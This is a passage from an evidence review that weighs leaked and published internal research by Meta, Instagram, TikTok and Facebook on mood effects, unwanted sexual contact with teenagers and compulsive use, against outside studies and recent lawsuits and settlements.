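| Quitting Instagram, women aged 18 to 24, 2020 | 0.111 SD | 54.4th percentile |
| Psychological interventions, such as cognitive behavioral therapy | 0.27 SD | 60.6th percentile |

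The Facebook result is very unlikely to be a fluke. Its margin of error runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.09 SD. The Instagram result is less certain. It would pass the usual statistical threshold on its own, but the researchers examined 61 outcomes, most of them political, and about three would pass by chance even if quitting did nothing. Once they corrected for this, it no longer passed. On both platforms happiness improved most and anxiety least, and the fall in anxiety was too small to distinguish from zero.

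These effects are much smaller than the average of 0.22 SD that Burnell and colleagues found across trials of cutting back. They are also smaller than most of the results from the seven earlier trials that Allcott and colleagues collected, which ranged from 0.02 SD to 0.47 SD. The largest result came from a trial with 140 people. Small trials give erratic estimates, and striking results are probably more likely to be published, which pushes the average up. The one-week control group may also have removed some of the expectation effect that had inflated earlier results. If so, Meta was right that expectations distort trials like its pilot, but the improvement remained when researchers took more care to account for expectations.

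### Young women, and the people the trial left out

The largest gain from quitting Instagram was among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 SD. In the other three groups by age and sex, the gain was less than half as large and could have been zero. This fits the earlier evidence that Instagram makes some girls and young women feel worse about their bodies. But the researchers had not specified the comparison in advance, and splitting a sample in enough ways will produce a group that stands out by chance. The differences among the four groups also fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

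On Facebook, by contrast, people over 35 gained more from quitting than younger users did. The trials found no clear sign that heavy users, or people who had felt worse at the start, gained more than others. The 2018 trial had found that unhappier people gained more, so it remains uncertain whether platforms harm vulnerable users most.

The participants were adults, so the results cannot show how quitting would affect children. A 14-year-old might be more sensitive than an adult to other people's approval and might have more of their friendships on the app, so leaving it could be more of a relief or more of a loss. The participants were also unusual among adults. Fewer than one in 100 of the people Meta invited ended up in the study, and those who wanted more than $25 a week to leave could not take part. The researchers weighted the sample to resemble each platform's users, but only on traits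 they had measured.

Participants also gave up just one app. People who left Instagram spent the time they saved, about 20 minutes a day, on other apps. People who left Facebook used it 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on apps fell by only about nine. The trials therefore mostly compared Facebook or Instagram with other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. If those apps affect mood similarly, the effect of leaving social media altogether could be larger.

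### Why both sides cite the same trials

In *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*, Allcott and Gentzkow (2025) write that their study "clearly demonstrates" that a break from social media can improve people's emotional states. A writer for the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) saw little evidence in the same study that social media hurts its users. The study's co-authors disagree about how far its results apply elsewhere.

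There is a larger debate about whether social media harms adolescents. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026), a chapter of the World Happiness Report, argues that the platforms are unsafe for young people and that their spread contributed substantially to the rise in depression and anxiety during the 2010s. The psychologists Christopher Ferguson, Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski are among those who doubt this. Odgers asked in the title of a 2024 article in Nature whether social media is "really behind an epidemic of teenage mental illness". Large sums of money depend on such questions. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states, according to AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

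Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a small effect. Suppose that 10% of an app's users have a mood low enough to worry a doctor, that mood scores follow a bell curve, and that quitting raises everyone's score by 0.060 SD. That share would then fall to about 9%. A skeptic can reasonably call a change of one person in 100 small, while a health official can reasonably call it large because it amounts to 100,000 people for every 10 million users.

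Between 2008 and 2022, psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 SD on a set of questions similar to the one used in the trials. By the same arithmetic, a change of that size would raise the share with a worryingly low mood from 10% to about 18%. Quitting Instagram improved mood in this age group by about a sixth as much. Allcott and colleagues warn that we cannot infer from this ratio how much of the trend Instagram caused, because one person leaving for five weeks is very different from a whole generation joining for 15 years.

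Haidt and Rausch consider that difference central. They are mainly concerned with adolescents who use social media for five or more hours a day over a long period, and they put the average American teenager at nearly five hours. The Instagram trial's control group spent about 25 minutes a day on Instagram's mobile app. Quitting alone may also differ from quitting together. In a 2023 study led by Leonardo Bursztyn, which Haidt and Rausch describe, college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers asked about a month in which most others on campus gave up the apps too, students were, on average, willing to pay for it to happen.

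Bursztyn's result is good evidence that some people stay on these apps because others do. But it measures what students would pay and doesn't show how much happier they would be. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin studied how mood changes when a whole community joins a platform. They compared American colleges that got Facebook early with colleges that got it later, in 2004 and 2005, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 SD. This effect is about 40% larger than that of quitting Facebook in 2020, but still modest. Facebook had no news feed then, so the comparison with today's platforms is loose.

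The two sides also differ over how much proof they need. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to judge the safety of social media by the standard of a civil court. They argue that restricting it by mistake would only make children wait a few years for an account, while wrongly declaring it safe would leave millions exposed to harm. This is a sensible approach to policy, though it probably understates what some teenagers would lose. In a survey Haidt and Rausch cite, 52% of American teenagers said that what they see on social media makes them feel more accepted or supported. The argument also has no bearing on how large the effect is, so someone could accept it, favor a minimum age of 16, and still think that social media played only a minor part in the rise of adolescent depression.

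Haidt and Rausch rely on seven kinds of evidence. Two of them are studies without random assignment, which either compare heavier and lighter users or follow the same people over time. Allcott and colleagues tried both methods on their own data and compared the results with those from the randomized trials. The non-randomized estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, and sometimes had the wrong sign. This is a problem both for people who use correlations to show that social media does great harm and for those who use weak correlations to show that it does none.

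Haidt and Rausch also cite direct harms, such as sexual extortion and cyberbullying, in arguing that the platforms are unsafe. These harms would barely affect the average mood measured in a trial. For depression and anxiety alone, the effect on adolescents could be large only if long, heavy use shared with friends were several times more harmful than the adult trials suggest. That is possible, but the trials don't provide evidence for it.

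### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Australia has barred people under 16 from holding social media accounts since December 2025. The ban affects adolescents and applies to all of them at once, neither of which was possible in the American trials. It could therefore reveal benefits that people don't get by quitting on their own.

Because Australia's ban is not a randomized trial, researchers have to measure its effect by comparing young Australians with slightly older ones, with teenagers abroad or with earlier years, and allow for anything else that changed at the same time. They also need to know how many children actually left the platforms. Platforms generally barred children under 13 already, and Morris notes that children easily found ways around that rule.

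If leaving social media improved adolescents' mood by 0.060 SD, as leaving Facebook did for adults, and only half of those affected by the ban left, the average improvement would be 0.030 SD, which an ordinary national survey would probably miss. Any benefit of quitting together would also be weaker if some friends stayed online. Finding no change in average mood would therefore be weak evidence against harm unless most children had complied.

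### Direction and size

Meta's researchers were probably right that quitting Facebook improves mood. Adults who leave for a few weeks feel somewhat better on average, and the 2020 trial supports this with thousands of people and a better control group than most studies have. The trial confirmed only some of the pilot's findings. It found a small fall in depression among people who quit but could not confirm a fall in anxiety, and its mood questions did not cover loneliness or social comparison.

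Leaving one app for a few weeks has a small effect on adults' mood, most likely under 0.1 SD. Whether Meta's researchers got the size right can't be tested while their figures stay sealed. The closest evidence on adolescents in these trials is a tentative, modest gain of 0.111 SD among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram. This gives some reason to expect harm to teenage girls too, but not enough to estimate confidently how much.

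## Unwanted sexual contact and bullying on Instagram

The researchers who studied quitting needed thousands of volunteers to detect a small change in average mood. A slight drop in mood across millions of people is a diffuse harm, and direct harms are much easier to find. If a stranger sends a 14-year-old a sexual message on Instagram, she knows that it happened and where, and a researcher only has to ask her. Instagram's staff counted several direct harms in 2021 and found them far more common than Meta's public statistics suggested.

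### The 2021 survey

Arturo Béjar ran Facebook's user safety group until 2015. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he says he returned in 2019 because his daughter and her friends had faced repeated sexual advances and harassment on social media since they were 14. While he was back, Instagram's researchers ran the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework survey, which reached 237,923 users in June and July 2021.

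According to Instagram (2024), a deck of the researchers' slides that became a court exhibit, the survey covered 22 kinds of bad experience, ranging from serious ones such as bullying and unwanted sexual advances to nuisances such as too many ads or the app freezing. Each person got questions about five topics picked at random, so an average of about 54,000 people answered on each topic. They could say the experience had happened in the past seven days, had happened earlier, or had never happened.

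| Experience in the past seven days | Users aged 13 to 15 |
|---|---|
| Saw nudity or sexual images they didn't want to see | Nearly 20% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 13% |
| Were the target of bullying | 14.4% of boys, 8.6% of girls |
| Saw someone harm themselves or threaten to | 8.4% |

The nudity figure became public only in February 2026, when Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters on a deposition by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. Malwarebytes' *Instagram flagged explicit messages to minors in 2018* (2026) reports the self-harm figure from the same court filing.

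Across all ages, 68.6% of people who had received an unwanted advance said it came in a direct message, and 93.8% said they didn't know the sender. Only 2.1% knew the sender offline.

Instagram had withheld its recent safety changes from some users, so the survey also served as an A/B test of those changes. Users with the changes were less likely to report disturbing images or trouble posting. The slides list no significant improvement in unwanted advances or bullying. Instagram asked both groups about a problem only if a team had been working on it, so either nobody in that division was working on sexual advances in early 2021 or the work had made no detectable difference.

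### Why other counts were so much lower

Meta's usual public measure is prevalence, the share of all views that are of content breaking its rules. If 1,000 teenagers each see 1,000 posts and messages in a week, and 130 of them receive one sexual message from a stranger, a survey would put the rate at 13%. Prevalence would be 130 in a million, or 0.013%, even if every one of those messages broke a rule. Both figures are correct, but a parent who wants to know how likely a child is to receive such a message needs the survey figure.

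Content often upsets people without breaking any rule, as when a photo of a party hurts a classmate who wasn't invited. Béjar's earlier team at Facebook had found that well over 90% of the problems people reported did not technically violate company policy. In half of the cases teenagers described as most intense, the material looked harmless to staff.

Counting complaints doesn't solve this, because few people complain. After a bad experience, users in the 2021 survey most often blocked or muted the account, and next most often closed the app. In September 2023, Béjar could still find no way for a minor to flag a conversation as containing an unwanted sexual advance. Some children may also not know how to complain. In Internet Matters' *Understanding and improving how children report online harm* (2025), 79% of children supported more education about it.

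### What Béjar told executives

On 5 October 2021 Béjar emailed Mark Zuckerberg and other senior leaders. He told them that 51% of users had a bad experience on Instagram every week, that 1% of those people reported it, and that 2% of those who reported it got the material taken down. By those figures, one in 5,000 people who had a bad experience got the material taken down.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 51% is probably the survey's 51.6%, the share of people who had experienced at least one of the five things they were asked about. Some of those people had only had the app crash or seen too many ads, so they had nothing to report. Teenagers could report well over 1% of sexual advances, even if the proportion is still low.

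Béjar also gave executives figures for users aged 13 to 15 that turned out to be too high. He wrote that 24.4% had received unwanted advances in the past week, which the research team later revised to 13%. He put bullying at 21.8%, well above the later results for both boys and girls. The lower numbers are still alarming, but an insider with access to the data had overestimated even an easily defined harm by almost a factor of two.

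Béjar said that Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, expressed sympathy for his daughter but offered no concrete ideas. He said Mosseri asked for a meeting and Zuckerberg never replied. When Béjar testified two years later, Meta responded that countless people were working on young users' safety every day (Fortune, 2023).

In his deposition, Mosseri said the company generally doesn't share survey results and that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic". A Meta spokesman said the nudity figure came from asking users, not from reviewing posts.

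### How far to trust the answers

Mosseri's objection has real force against the surveys on body image, which asked girls to work out why they felt bad. It has less force here, because staff could count sexual messages without first winning an argument about cause and effect. (Whether the same teenager would have received similar messages on another app is a causal question, but the count doesn't depend on it.)

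The survey asked whether users knew the sender but not how old the sender was, so it can't show how many of the 13% had heard from an adult. Some of the strangers may have been bots. In interviews that Instagram held in 2019, a 14-year-old described fake accounts that sent her links to sex videos. "Unwanted sexual advances" could cover anything from that kind of spam to a man trying to arrange a meeting, and these need different remedies.

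People also tend to remember striking events as more recent than they were, which would push a seven-day figure up. Some teenagers also give joke answers. Another flaw probably pushed the figures down. The survey asked for age only at the end, and about a third of respondents quit before reaching that question. Those who had reported a bad experience had to answer several follow-up questions first, so they had more chances to quit before they could be counted as 13 to 15. Nobody outside Meta can tell which of these errors was largest.

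### Earlier warnings about strangers

Guy Rosen, a senior Facebook executive, raised the problem before Béjar did. In August 2018 he wrote to Mosseri about strangers who look up a girl on Instagram or Facebook and start messaging her: "That is where all the bad stuff happens". The school districts' lawyers quote the email in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment*. Malwarebytes notes that about six years passed before Instagram started blurring explicit images in messages.

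In autumn 2019 an Instagram researcher interviewed users in Los Angeles. Almost all of them thought that younger users should start with private accounts, and the researcher recommended making this the default for every teenager. The company asked its growth team what effect that would have. One reply was "This will likely smash engagement", and the team later estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. In April 2020 the company decided against new defaults. According to the districts' brief, the change would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in direct messages.

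Two researchers then wrote an internal note supporting the decision, arguing that stricter settings would stop new users from making good connections with people they didn't know. In private messages, researchers called the outcome close to the "worst-case scenario". Leadership had asked them for a story to fit a decision it had already made. A reassuring internal document can be as misleading as an alarming one, because someone who found only this note would conclude that Instagram's researchers thought the existing settings were best for teenagers.

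Staff also found that Instagram's suggestions were introducing adults to children. An internal audit in 2022 found that the feature "Accounts You May Follow" had recommended 1.4 million potentially inappropriate adults to teenagers in a single day. In 2023, employees found that over three months the feature had recommended nearly two million minors to adults whom Meta classed as groomers, and that 22% of those recommendations led to a follow request. These figures come from Meta's logs rather than anyone's memory, but they depend on how well Meta identified suspicious adults, and the brief gives no error rate.

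Vaishnavi Jayakumar, a former head of safety and well-being at Instagram, testified that when she joined in 2020, an account could commit 16 violations for prostitution and sexual solicitation before Meta suspended it on the 17th. She called this a very high threshold by industry standards. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied in 2025 that the company removes accounts as soon as someone flags them for sex trafficking. That describes the current policy and doesn't contradict her description of the earlier one. Her testimony is good evidence that the rule was lax, but it doesn't show how many teenagers those accounts reached.

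### Evidence from outside the company

Independent surveys also found that these experiences are common, but their numbers don't closely match Instagram's. In Pew Research Center's *Teens and Cyberbullying 2022*, nearly half of 1,316 American teenagers said that someone had bullied or harassed them online at some point, not necessarily on Instagram. Older girls were especially likely to say so, whereas in Instagram's survey the boys aged 13 to 15 reported more bullying than the girls. The two surveys defined bullying differently, which may explain the contrast.

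Pew also found that 17% of teenagers had ever received explicit images they hadn't asked for, which is hard to reconcile with nearly 20% of Instagram's youngest users seeing unwanted sexual images in one week. Instagram's question included images in the feed, but Mosseri said that people sent most explicit images in private messages. Instagram surveyed people in many countries who were using the app, while Pew surveyed American teenagers whether or not they used the app. Teenagers may also admit less to a pollster if a parent is nearby. Still, the gap is a reason to treat Instagram's percentages as rough.

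Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, found a rise in online sexual advances towards boys aged 9 to 12. Instagram's survey had no age group below 13, so it would have missed younger children who used the app against its rules.

Reports to child protection bodies are a poor check on any of these figures. In the United States, most of them come from the platforms, so the totals depend on how hard each company looks. Meta's removal counts would similarly have made Instagram look safer than Facebook. In 2020, employees found 38 times as many inappropriate interactions between adults and minors in Instagram's direct messages as on Facebook Messenger, but Meta's software was automatically removing about 90 times as many of them on Facebook as on Instagram.

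This evidence partly supports Béjar's warning. Unwanted sexual contact was common among young teenagers on Instagram, and it came largely through messages from strangers, as he and others had said. The 13% figure is a reasonable estimate, but nobody outside the company has reproduced it.

In September 2024, Meta adopted much of what its researchers had recommended when it introduced Teen Accounts, which are private by default and limit who can message a teenager. Béjar and academic researchers tested the protections a year later for Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025). Of 47 safety tools, they judged 30 ineffective or no longer available, nine useful but limited, and eight fully working. Béjar was by then a prominent critic of Meta, and campaign groups published the report, so its ratings deserve some caution. Meta called the report "deeply subjective" in a statement to TIME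 and said teenagers with the new accounts were experiencing less unwanted contact.

Both could be right, because a tester can show that a determined adult can get around a barrier even if most adults never try. If Meta's statement is accurate, it also supports the researchers who argued for private accounts in 2019. No one can test their estimate of 5.4 million interactions a day without the company's data, but asking the 2021 questions again in the same words would show whether the problem has shrunk.

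### The New Mexico case

New Mexico sued Meta in 2023, alleging that its platforms had become a "breeding ground" for child predators and that it had misled users about safety. After a trial of nearly seven weeks, a jury found against the company on 24 March 2026. According to Fortune (2026), jurors agreed that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had engaged in "unconscionable" practices that took advantage of children's inexperience.

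The penalty was $375 million. The state had sought about $2.1 billion, according to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators* (2026), and the jury awarded the legal maximum of $5,000 per violation, which implies 75,000 violations. These were breaches of consumer law, so their number is not an estimate of how many children were harmed.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the second phase on 6 August 2026. According to Newsday's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026), Meta must pay $567 million over five years, of which $420 million will fund treatment for young people. It must also regularly explain its safety features to users, improve how it estimates age, and give schools a way to flag children who may be under 13. The judge declined to order age verification for children under 13 because federal privacy law restricts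 collecting their data and because he thought it unfair to impose such checks on Meta alone.

The two sums total $942 million, about 1.6% of Meta's 2025 profit. Meta said it would appeal both decisions. Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) describes a $25 billion order from October 2026 in a separate New Mexico case about privacy and content moderation on Facebook.

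The August order requires Meta to report twice a year on its compliance. Béjar had asked Congress for a regular public survey of how many teenagers had received unwanted sexual advances in the past seven days, which would be more informative.

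## Compulsive use of TikTok and Facebook

Staff at TikTok and Facebook tried to find out how many users had trouble stopping, and how it affected them. Teenagers find compulsive use harder to report than sexual messages from strangers, because wanting to keep watching videos and being unable to stop can feel much the same.

TikTok's internal findings became public by accident. In October 2024 a group of 14 state attorneys general, who had investigated the company for more than two years, sued it in separate cases and blacked out their quotations from its internal documents. Kentucky's redactions failed. Sylvia Goodman, a reporter for Kentucky Public Radio, could read all the hidden text by pasting it into a new file, as she explains in Louisville Public Media's *Kentucky's TikTok lawsuit revealed executives knew about app's effect on teens*. A state judge then sealed the complaint, so outsiders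 can read only the excerpts that reporters chose from the passages the state's lawyers had selected.

*States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports that TikTok staff wrote that compulsive use "correlates with a slew of negative mental health effects", including more anxiety and the loss of analytical skills, memory formation and empathy. They also made a causal claim, that compulsive use "interferes with" sleep, work, school and time with loved ones. An internal group called TikTank described compulsive use as "rampant", but the public quotations don't include a percentage or a definition, so readers can't check the claim.

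One unnamed executive said the recommendation algorithm drew children in, and warned colleagues that it might displace "sleep, and eating, and moving around the room".

### From 260 videos to "addicted"

TikTok's staff used the term "habit moment" for when a new user has watched at least 260 videos in their first week with an account. They shared the figure in presentations about retaining users, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*.

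Kentucky's lawyers changed this finding in two ways. They called the habit an addiction, writing that a user who passes 260 videos "is likely to become addicted to the platform". They also replaced the week with the shortest time it could take to watch 260 videos. Some TikTok videos last only 8 seconds, and 260 of those take 34 minutes and 40 seconds. The lawyers concluded that "in under 35 minutes, an average user is likely to become addicted".

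The average user doesn't watch only the shortest videos. At 30 seconds each, 260 videos take more than two hours. But 260 videos is also a very low threshold for a whole week. Teenagers were spending about 108 minutes a day on TikTok, so a new user watching at that rate would pass it within the week unless the videos averaged almost three minutes. If 260 videos made people addicted, nearly every teenager who used the app regularly would be addicted.

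The figure of 260 videos is doubtful even as a claim about habit. TikTok probably found it by comparing new users who stayed with new users who left. People who enjoy short videos will watch more of them in the first week and are also more likely to come back, so such a comparison can't show that watching 260 videos forms the habit. Nobody can test the claim without TikTok's data.

TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". That fairly describes what the lawyers did with the 260 videos, and some of the documents were four or five years old by then. But in his statement Haurek did not identify any other misleading quotation or supply the missing context, which the company was in the best position to do.

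### The 60-minute reminder

In March 2023 TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily screen time limit for minors, saying this would help them manage their time. The limit is a prompt that users can easily bypass or turn off. When TikTok tested the prompts, teenagers' average daily use fell from 108.5 minutes to 107.

According to the complaint, TikTok had three measures of success for the tool. The first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and none was reducing time on the app. A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent", and the company planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers cut their use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. An executive said that TikTok's videos urging people to take a break made "a good talking point" with policymakers but were "not altogether effective".

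Like the rest, these quotations became public through the state's lawyers, but these fit a measured result. The small drop is little evidence of whether teenagers wanted to watch less, because the quotations show that TikTok had tested a weak tool and did not intend it to work much better.

### Facebook's survey of problematic use

Facebook studied the same subject in 2018 and published its results. Cheng, Burke and Davis (2019), in *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use*, surveyed 20,505 American users and matched their answers to four weeks of activity on the site. The researchers, all Facebook employees, avoided the word "addiction" because experts had not agreed on how to diagnose it. They studied problematic use instead, and counted a person only if she reported both of the following:

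- serious harm, meaning that Facebook hurt her relationships "very much", hurt her work or school performance "greatly", often cost her sleep, or had a "very negative" impact on her life
- little or no control over her time on the site, or strong worry about missing posts when she was away

By this definition, 3.1% of users had a problem. Cheng and colleagues called the figure an upper bound because many academic definitions are stricter and require, for example, harm in several areas of life, whereas theirs required harm in only one.

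The figure is an upper bound only in comparison with those stricter definitions, and the number of people Facebook harmed could be higher. The survey didn't count people who "sometimes" lost sleep, or people who had a problem but blamed something else for it. It also missed anyone whose account was deactivated at the time, and people with problematic use were 2.6 times as likely as others to have deactivated their accounts in the previous month. But some respondents may have blamed Facebook for problems it didn't cause.

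Even 3.1% is a lot of people on a service this large, at 3.1 million for every 100 million users. The rate was almost twice as high among people under 25 as among older users.

The school districts' lawyers later cited a second result from this survey, that another 55% of users had mild problematic use. Cheng and colleagues sorted people into only two groups, with no mild category. A label that fits more than half of users probably covers much ordinary regret about wasted time, so adding the two figures and calling the total addiction would be as misleading as Kentucky's 35-minute figure.

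In the activity logs, people with problematic use spent 21.6% more time on Facebook than similar users, but a smaller share of it on the News Feed. They also looked at more profiles and sent 62.7% more messages. Men were 1.4 times as likely as women to report a problem, although women spent more time on the site. People who had just been through a breakup were 2.4 times as likely to report a problem as people who had not. Loneliness may have led them to Facebook, or too much time on Facebook may have hurt the relationship. The researchers said their data couldn't separate the two explanations.

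### Habit, problematic use and addiction

Much of the argument over these documents comes from treating three claims as one.

| Claim | What it means | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Using an app now makes a person likelier to use it later | People who cut back for a while keep using it less afterwards |
| Problematic use | A person struggles to control her use, and it disrupts sleep, work, school or relationships | Reports of both, and improvement when she cuts back |
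| Addiction, in the medical sense | A cluster of symptoms such as craving, withdrawal and continuing despite harm | A clinician's assessment against agreed criteria |

A habit can be harmless, like brushing one's teeth. Addiction in the medical sense is harder to establish for social media than habit or compulsive use, because the DSM-5, the main American manual of mental disorders, has no diagnosis of social media addiction. The only behavioral addiction it recognizes is gambling disorder.

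Economists use "addiction" in a different sense. In *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song define it as habit formation combined with self-control problems, meaning that people plan to cut back and then don't. They describe an experiment they ran with about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and published in 2022. An app on each person's phone recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

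To test for habit, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, these participants were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. About a fifth of the reduction lasted without payment, which is good evidence of habit.

To test for self-control problems, they let other participants set daily limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and people usually couldn't override them on the spot. Someone with perfect self-control wouldn't need such a tool, but 89% of the people offered it used it, and the whole group's use of the apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Participants were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

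The 16% drop is more than ten times the drop from TikTok's reminder. The larger drop was among adult volunteers whom the researchers had guided through choosing their limits, while TikTok showed a prompt to teenagers. Still, the gap suggests that people will accept help in cutting back if it is hard to ignore.

Allcott and colleagues used an economic model to estimate from these results that people would use the apps 31% less if they had no self-control problems. Excess use was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. These estimates don't imply that the apps do more harm than good, because people can overuse something they value. In Facebook's survey, people with problematic use rated their time on the site as more valuable than other users did.

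This experiment supports the insiders on habit and loss of control. One large gap is that it did not include TikTok and took place before short videos had spread to most other platforms. The participants were adults with an average age of 34, though the results for those under 30 were similar.

### Do users overestimate their own addiction?

Facebook's survey and most later research rely on users' own accounts, so their accuracy depends partly on whether people can recognize an addiction in themselves. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood tested this with 380 American Instagram users, whose average age was 44. According to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only 2% had symptoms suggesting a risk of addiction.

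Two percent of 380 is about eight people, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 4%. Facebook's 3.1% falls within that range, which mildly supports it, although the two studies used different questions and covered different apps.

Anderson and Wood suspect that the news media have taught people to call a habit an addiction. They counted 4,383 American news articles over three years that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". In a second sample of 824 users, those prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed themselves more. Similarly, in Facebook's data, people with problematic use were about twice as likely as others to have seen posts about social media or phone addiction, although they may have gone looking for them.

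On TikTok, people's own judgments of whether they are addicted may be more accurate. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) compared whether TikTok users called themselves addicted with their scores on a list of symptoms. Fewer than 1% of those with the lowest scores said they were addicted, compared with 55% of those with high scores.

People can also underestimate how compulsive their use is. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song wrote in *Digital Addiction* (2021), an earlier version of their study, that participants seemed partly unaware of their own self-control problems. A person could easily use too dramatic a word for her habit and still underestimate how much time she will spend on her phone next week.

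The evidence that most users are medically addicted is poor. There is good evidence that many people have a habit they would like to weaken, and reasonable evidence that a few percent of adults have a serious problem. Facebook's finding is partly supported. The problem it described is real, but no outside team has confirmed the proportion of users affected with a comparable sample.

### Short videos, attention and anxiety

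TikTok's staff made a broader claim about what compulsive use does to the mind. The largest outside test is *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (2025), a meta-analysis by Nguyen and colleagues of 71 studies with 98,299 participants. People who used short-video apps more tended to have poorer attention. The correlation was −0.38, which means that differences in use go along with about 14% of the variation in attention. Heavier users also tended to be more anxious and stressed, with correlations of similar strength.

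Many of these studies measured scores on addiction questionnaires, so describing them as studies of "use" is misleading. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, points out that minutes watched had only a weak link to cognition and a still weaker one to mental health, while the questionnaire scores had stronger links. A writer for Reason similarly objected that the findings on attention came from 14 Chinese studies of people who scored as addicted.

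*Association Between Short-Form Video Use and Mental Health* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates problematic from routine use in 48 studies. Problematic use was associated with worse mental health, while routine use had no significant link to stress or negative mood. The paper also reports that routine users were less anxious, but the estimate in its summary falls outside its own margin of error, so that result deserves little weight until someone corrects it.

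This is roughly the pattern TikTok's staff described, since they had written about compulsive use, not all use. But the questionnaires make some of the correlation inevitable. Gunschera et al. (2026) note that a widely used addiction scale includes using social media to change one's mood. An anxious person who watches videos to calm down will score higher on such a scale even if the videos have no effect on her anxiety. And as esanum's *TikTok and Co* reports, many of the studies that Nguyen and colleagues pooled measured people only once, so they can't show whether the videos or the poor attention came first.

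So far, experiments support TikTok's staff more on sleep than on anxiety. When Allcott and colleagues got people to use social media less, participants reported fewer compulsive behaviors, a category that included losing sleep. Among the participants they paid, overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better. Anxiety did not change measurably, and the 2020 trial of quitting Facebook and Instagram did not confirm a fall either.

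The evidence partly supports TikTok's statement. Compulsive use is associated with anxiety and poor attention, and cutting back on similar apps seems to improve sleep and concentration, but nobody has shown that TikTok itself causes these problems. The claims about memory and reasoning remain unsettled because, as Nguyen and colleagues note, few researchers have studied them.

### The Los Angeles verdict

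Individual users have also taken these questions to court. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, to pay $6 million to a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley. Half the money was compensation and half was punitive damages, and Meta was responsible for 70% of the total, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Kaley started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. She testified that she hid in the school bathroom to check her likes, and that she developed depression and a distorted view of her body.

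Meta and Google pointed to records of abuse at home and noted that Kaley's own therapist had never listed social media as a cause of her problems. The jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming her, not whether they had created those problems. Jurors found that it was a substantial factor, which negligence can be even when other causes matter more.

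After hearing five weeks of evidence, the jury found the design of these apps partly responsible for Kaley's illness. The verdict doesn't show how many other users became ill in the same way, and it isn't a medical finding that Kaley was addicted. TikTok had settled before the trial for an undisclosed sum, so the jury didn't rule on its conduct. The case was a test for about 2,000 similar pending lawsuits.

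The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to order a new trial in June. Meta appealed in early July, and its spokesperson repeated that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Google also appealed within a week (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Throughout the trial, both companies had questioned whether the case intruded on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers had built their case on design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling to avoid that law. If the companies won on Section 230, the ruling would not settle whether those features are harmful.

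### Meta's settlement with the states

The larger case ended without a verdict. According to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*, a federal trial opened in Oakland in August 2026 over whether Meta had hidden or played down harm to minors. The states also accused the company of deliberately designing features to addict children. On 26 August, about a week into the trial, Meta agreed to settle with 47 states. AP puts the sum at $17 billion, and News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) reports that the deal also includes the District of Columbia and several territories.

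Meta had a strong reason to settle regardless of the evidence. It had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought a penalty that large was unlikely or impossible. The settlement came when Adam Mosseri had just begun to testify and before Mark Zuckerberg had appeared, so it cut off testimony that could have put more of the internal research in context.

The agreement's terms may be more informative than the payment. Meta agreed to limit features such as like counts, though its own Project Daisy suggests this will help very little. It also agreed to stop sending children push notifications during school hours. Facebook's researchers found in 2018 that people with problematic use received 27% more notifications than others, but couldn't tell whether the notifications contributed to the problematic use.

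The most promising term is a "hard cap" on children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook. It seems closer to the limits that cut adults' use by 16% than to the reminder that cut use of TikTok by 1.4%. However, those adults had chosen their own limits, and a 14-year-old who reaches the cap on Instagram can still open TikTok.

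## Games: voice chat with strangers, accidental purchases and loot boxes

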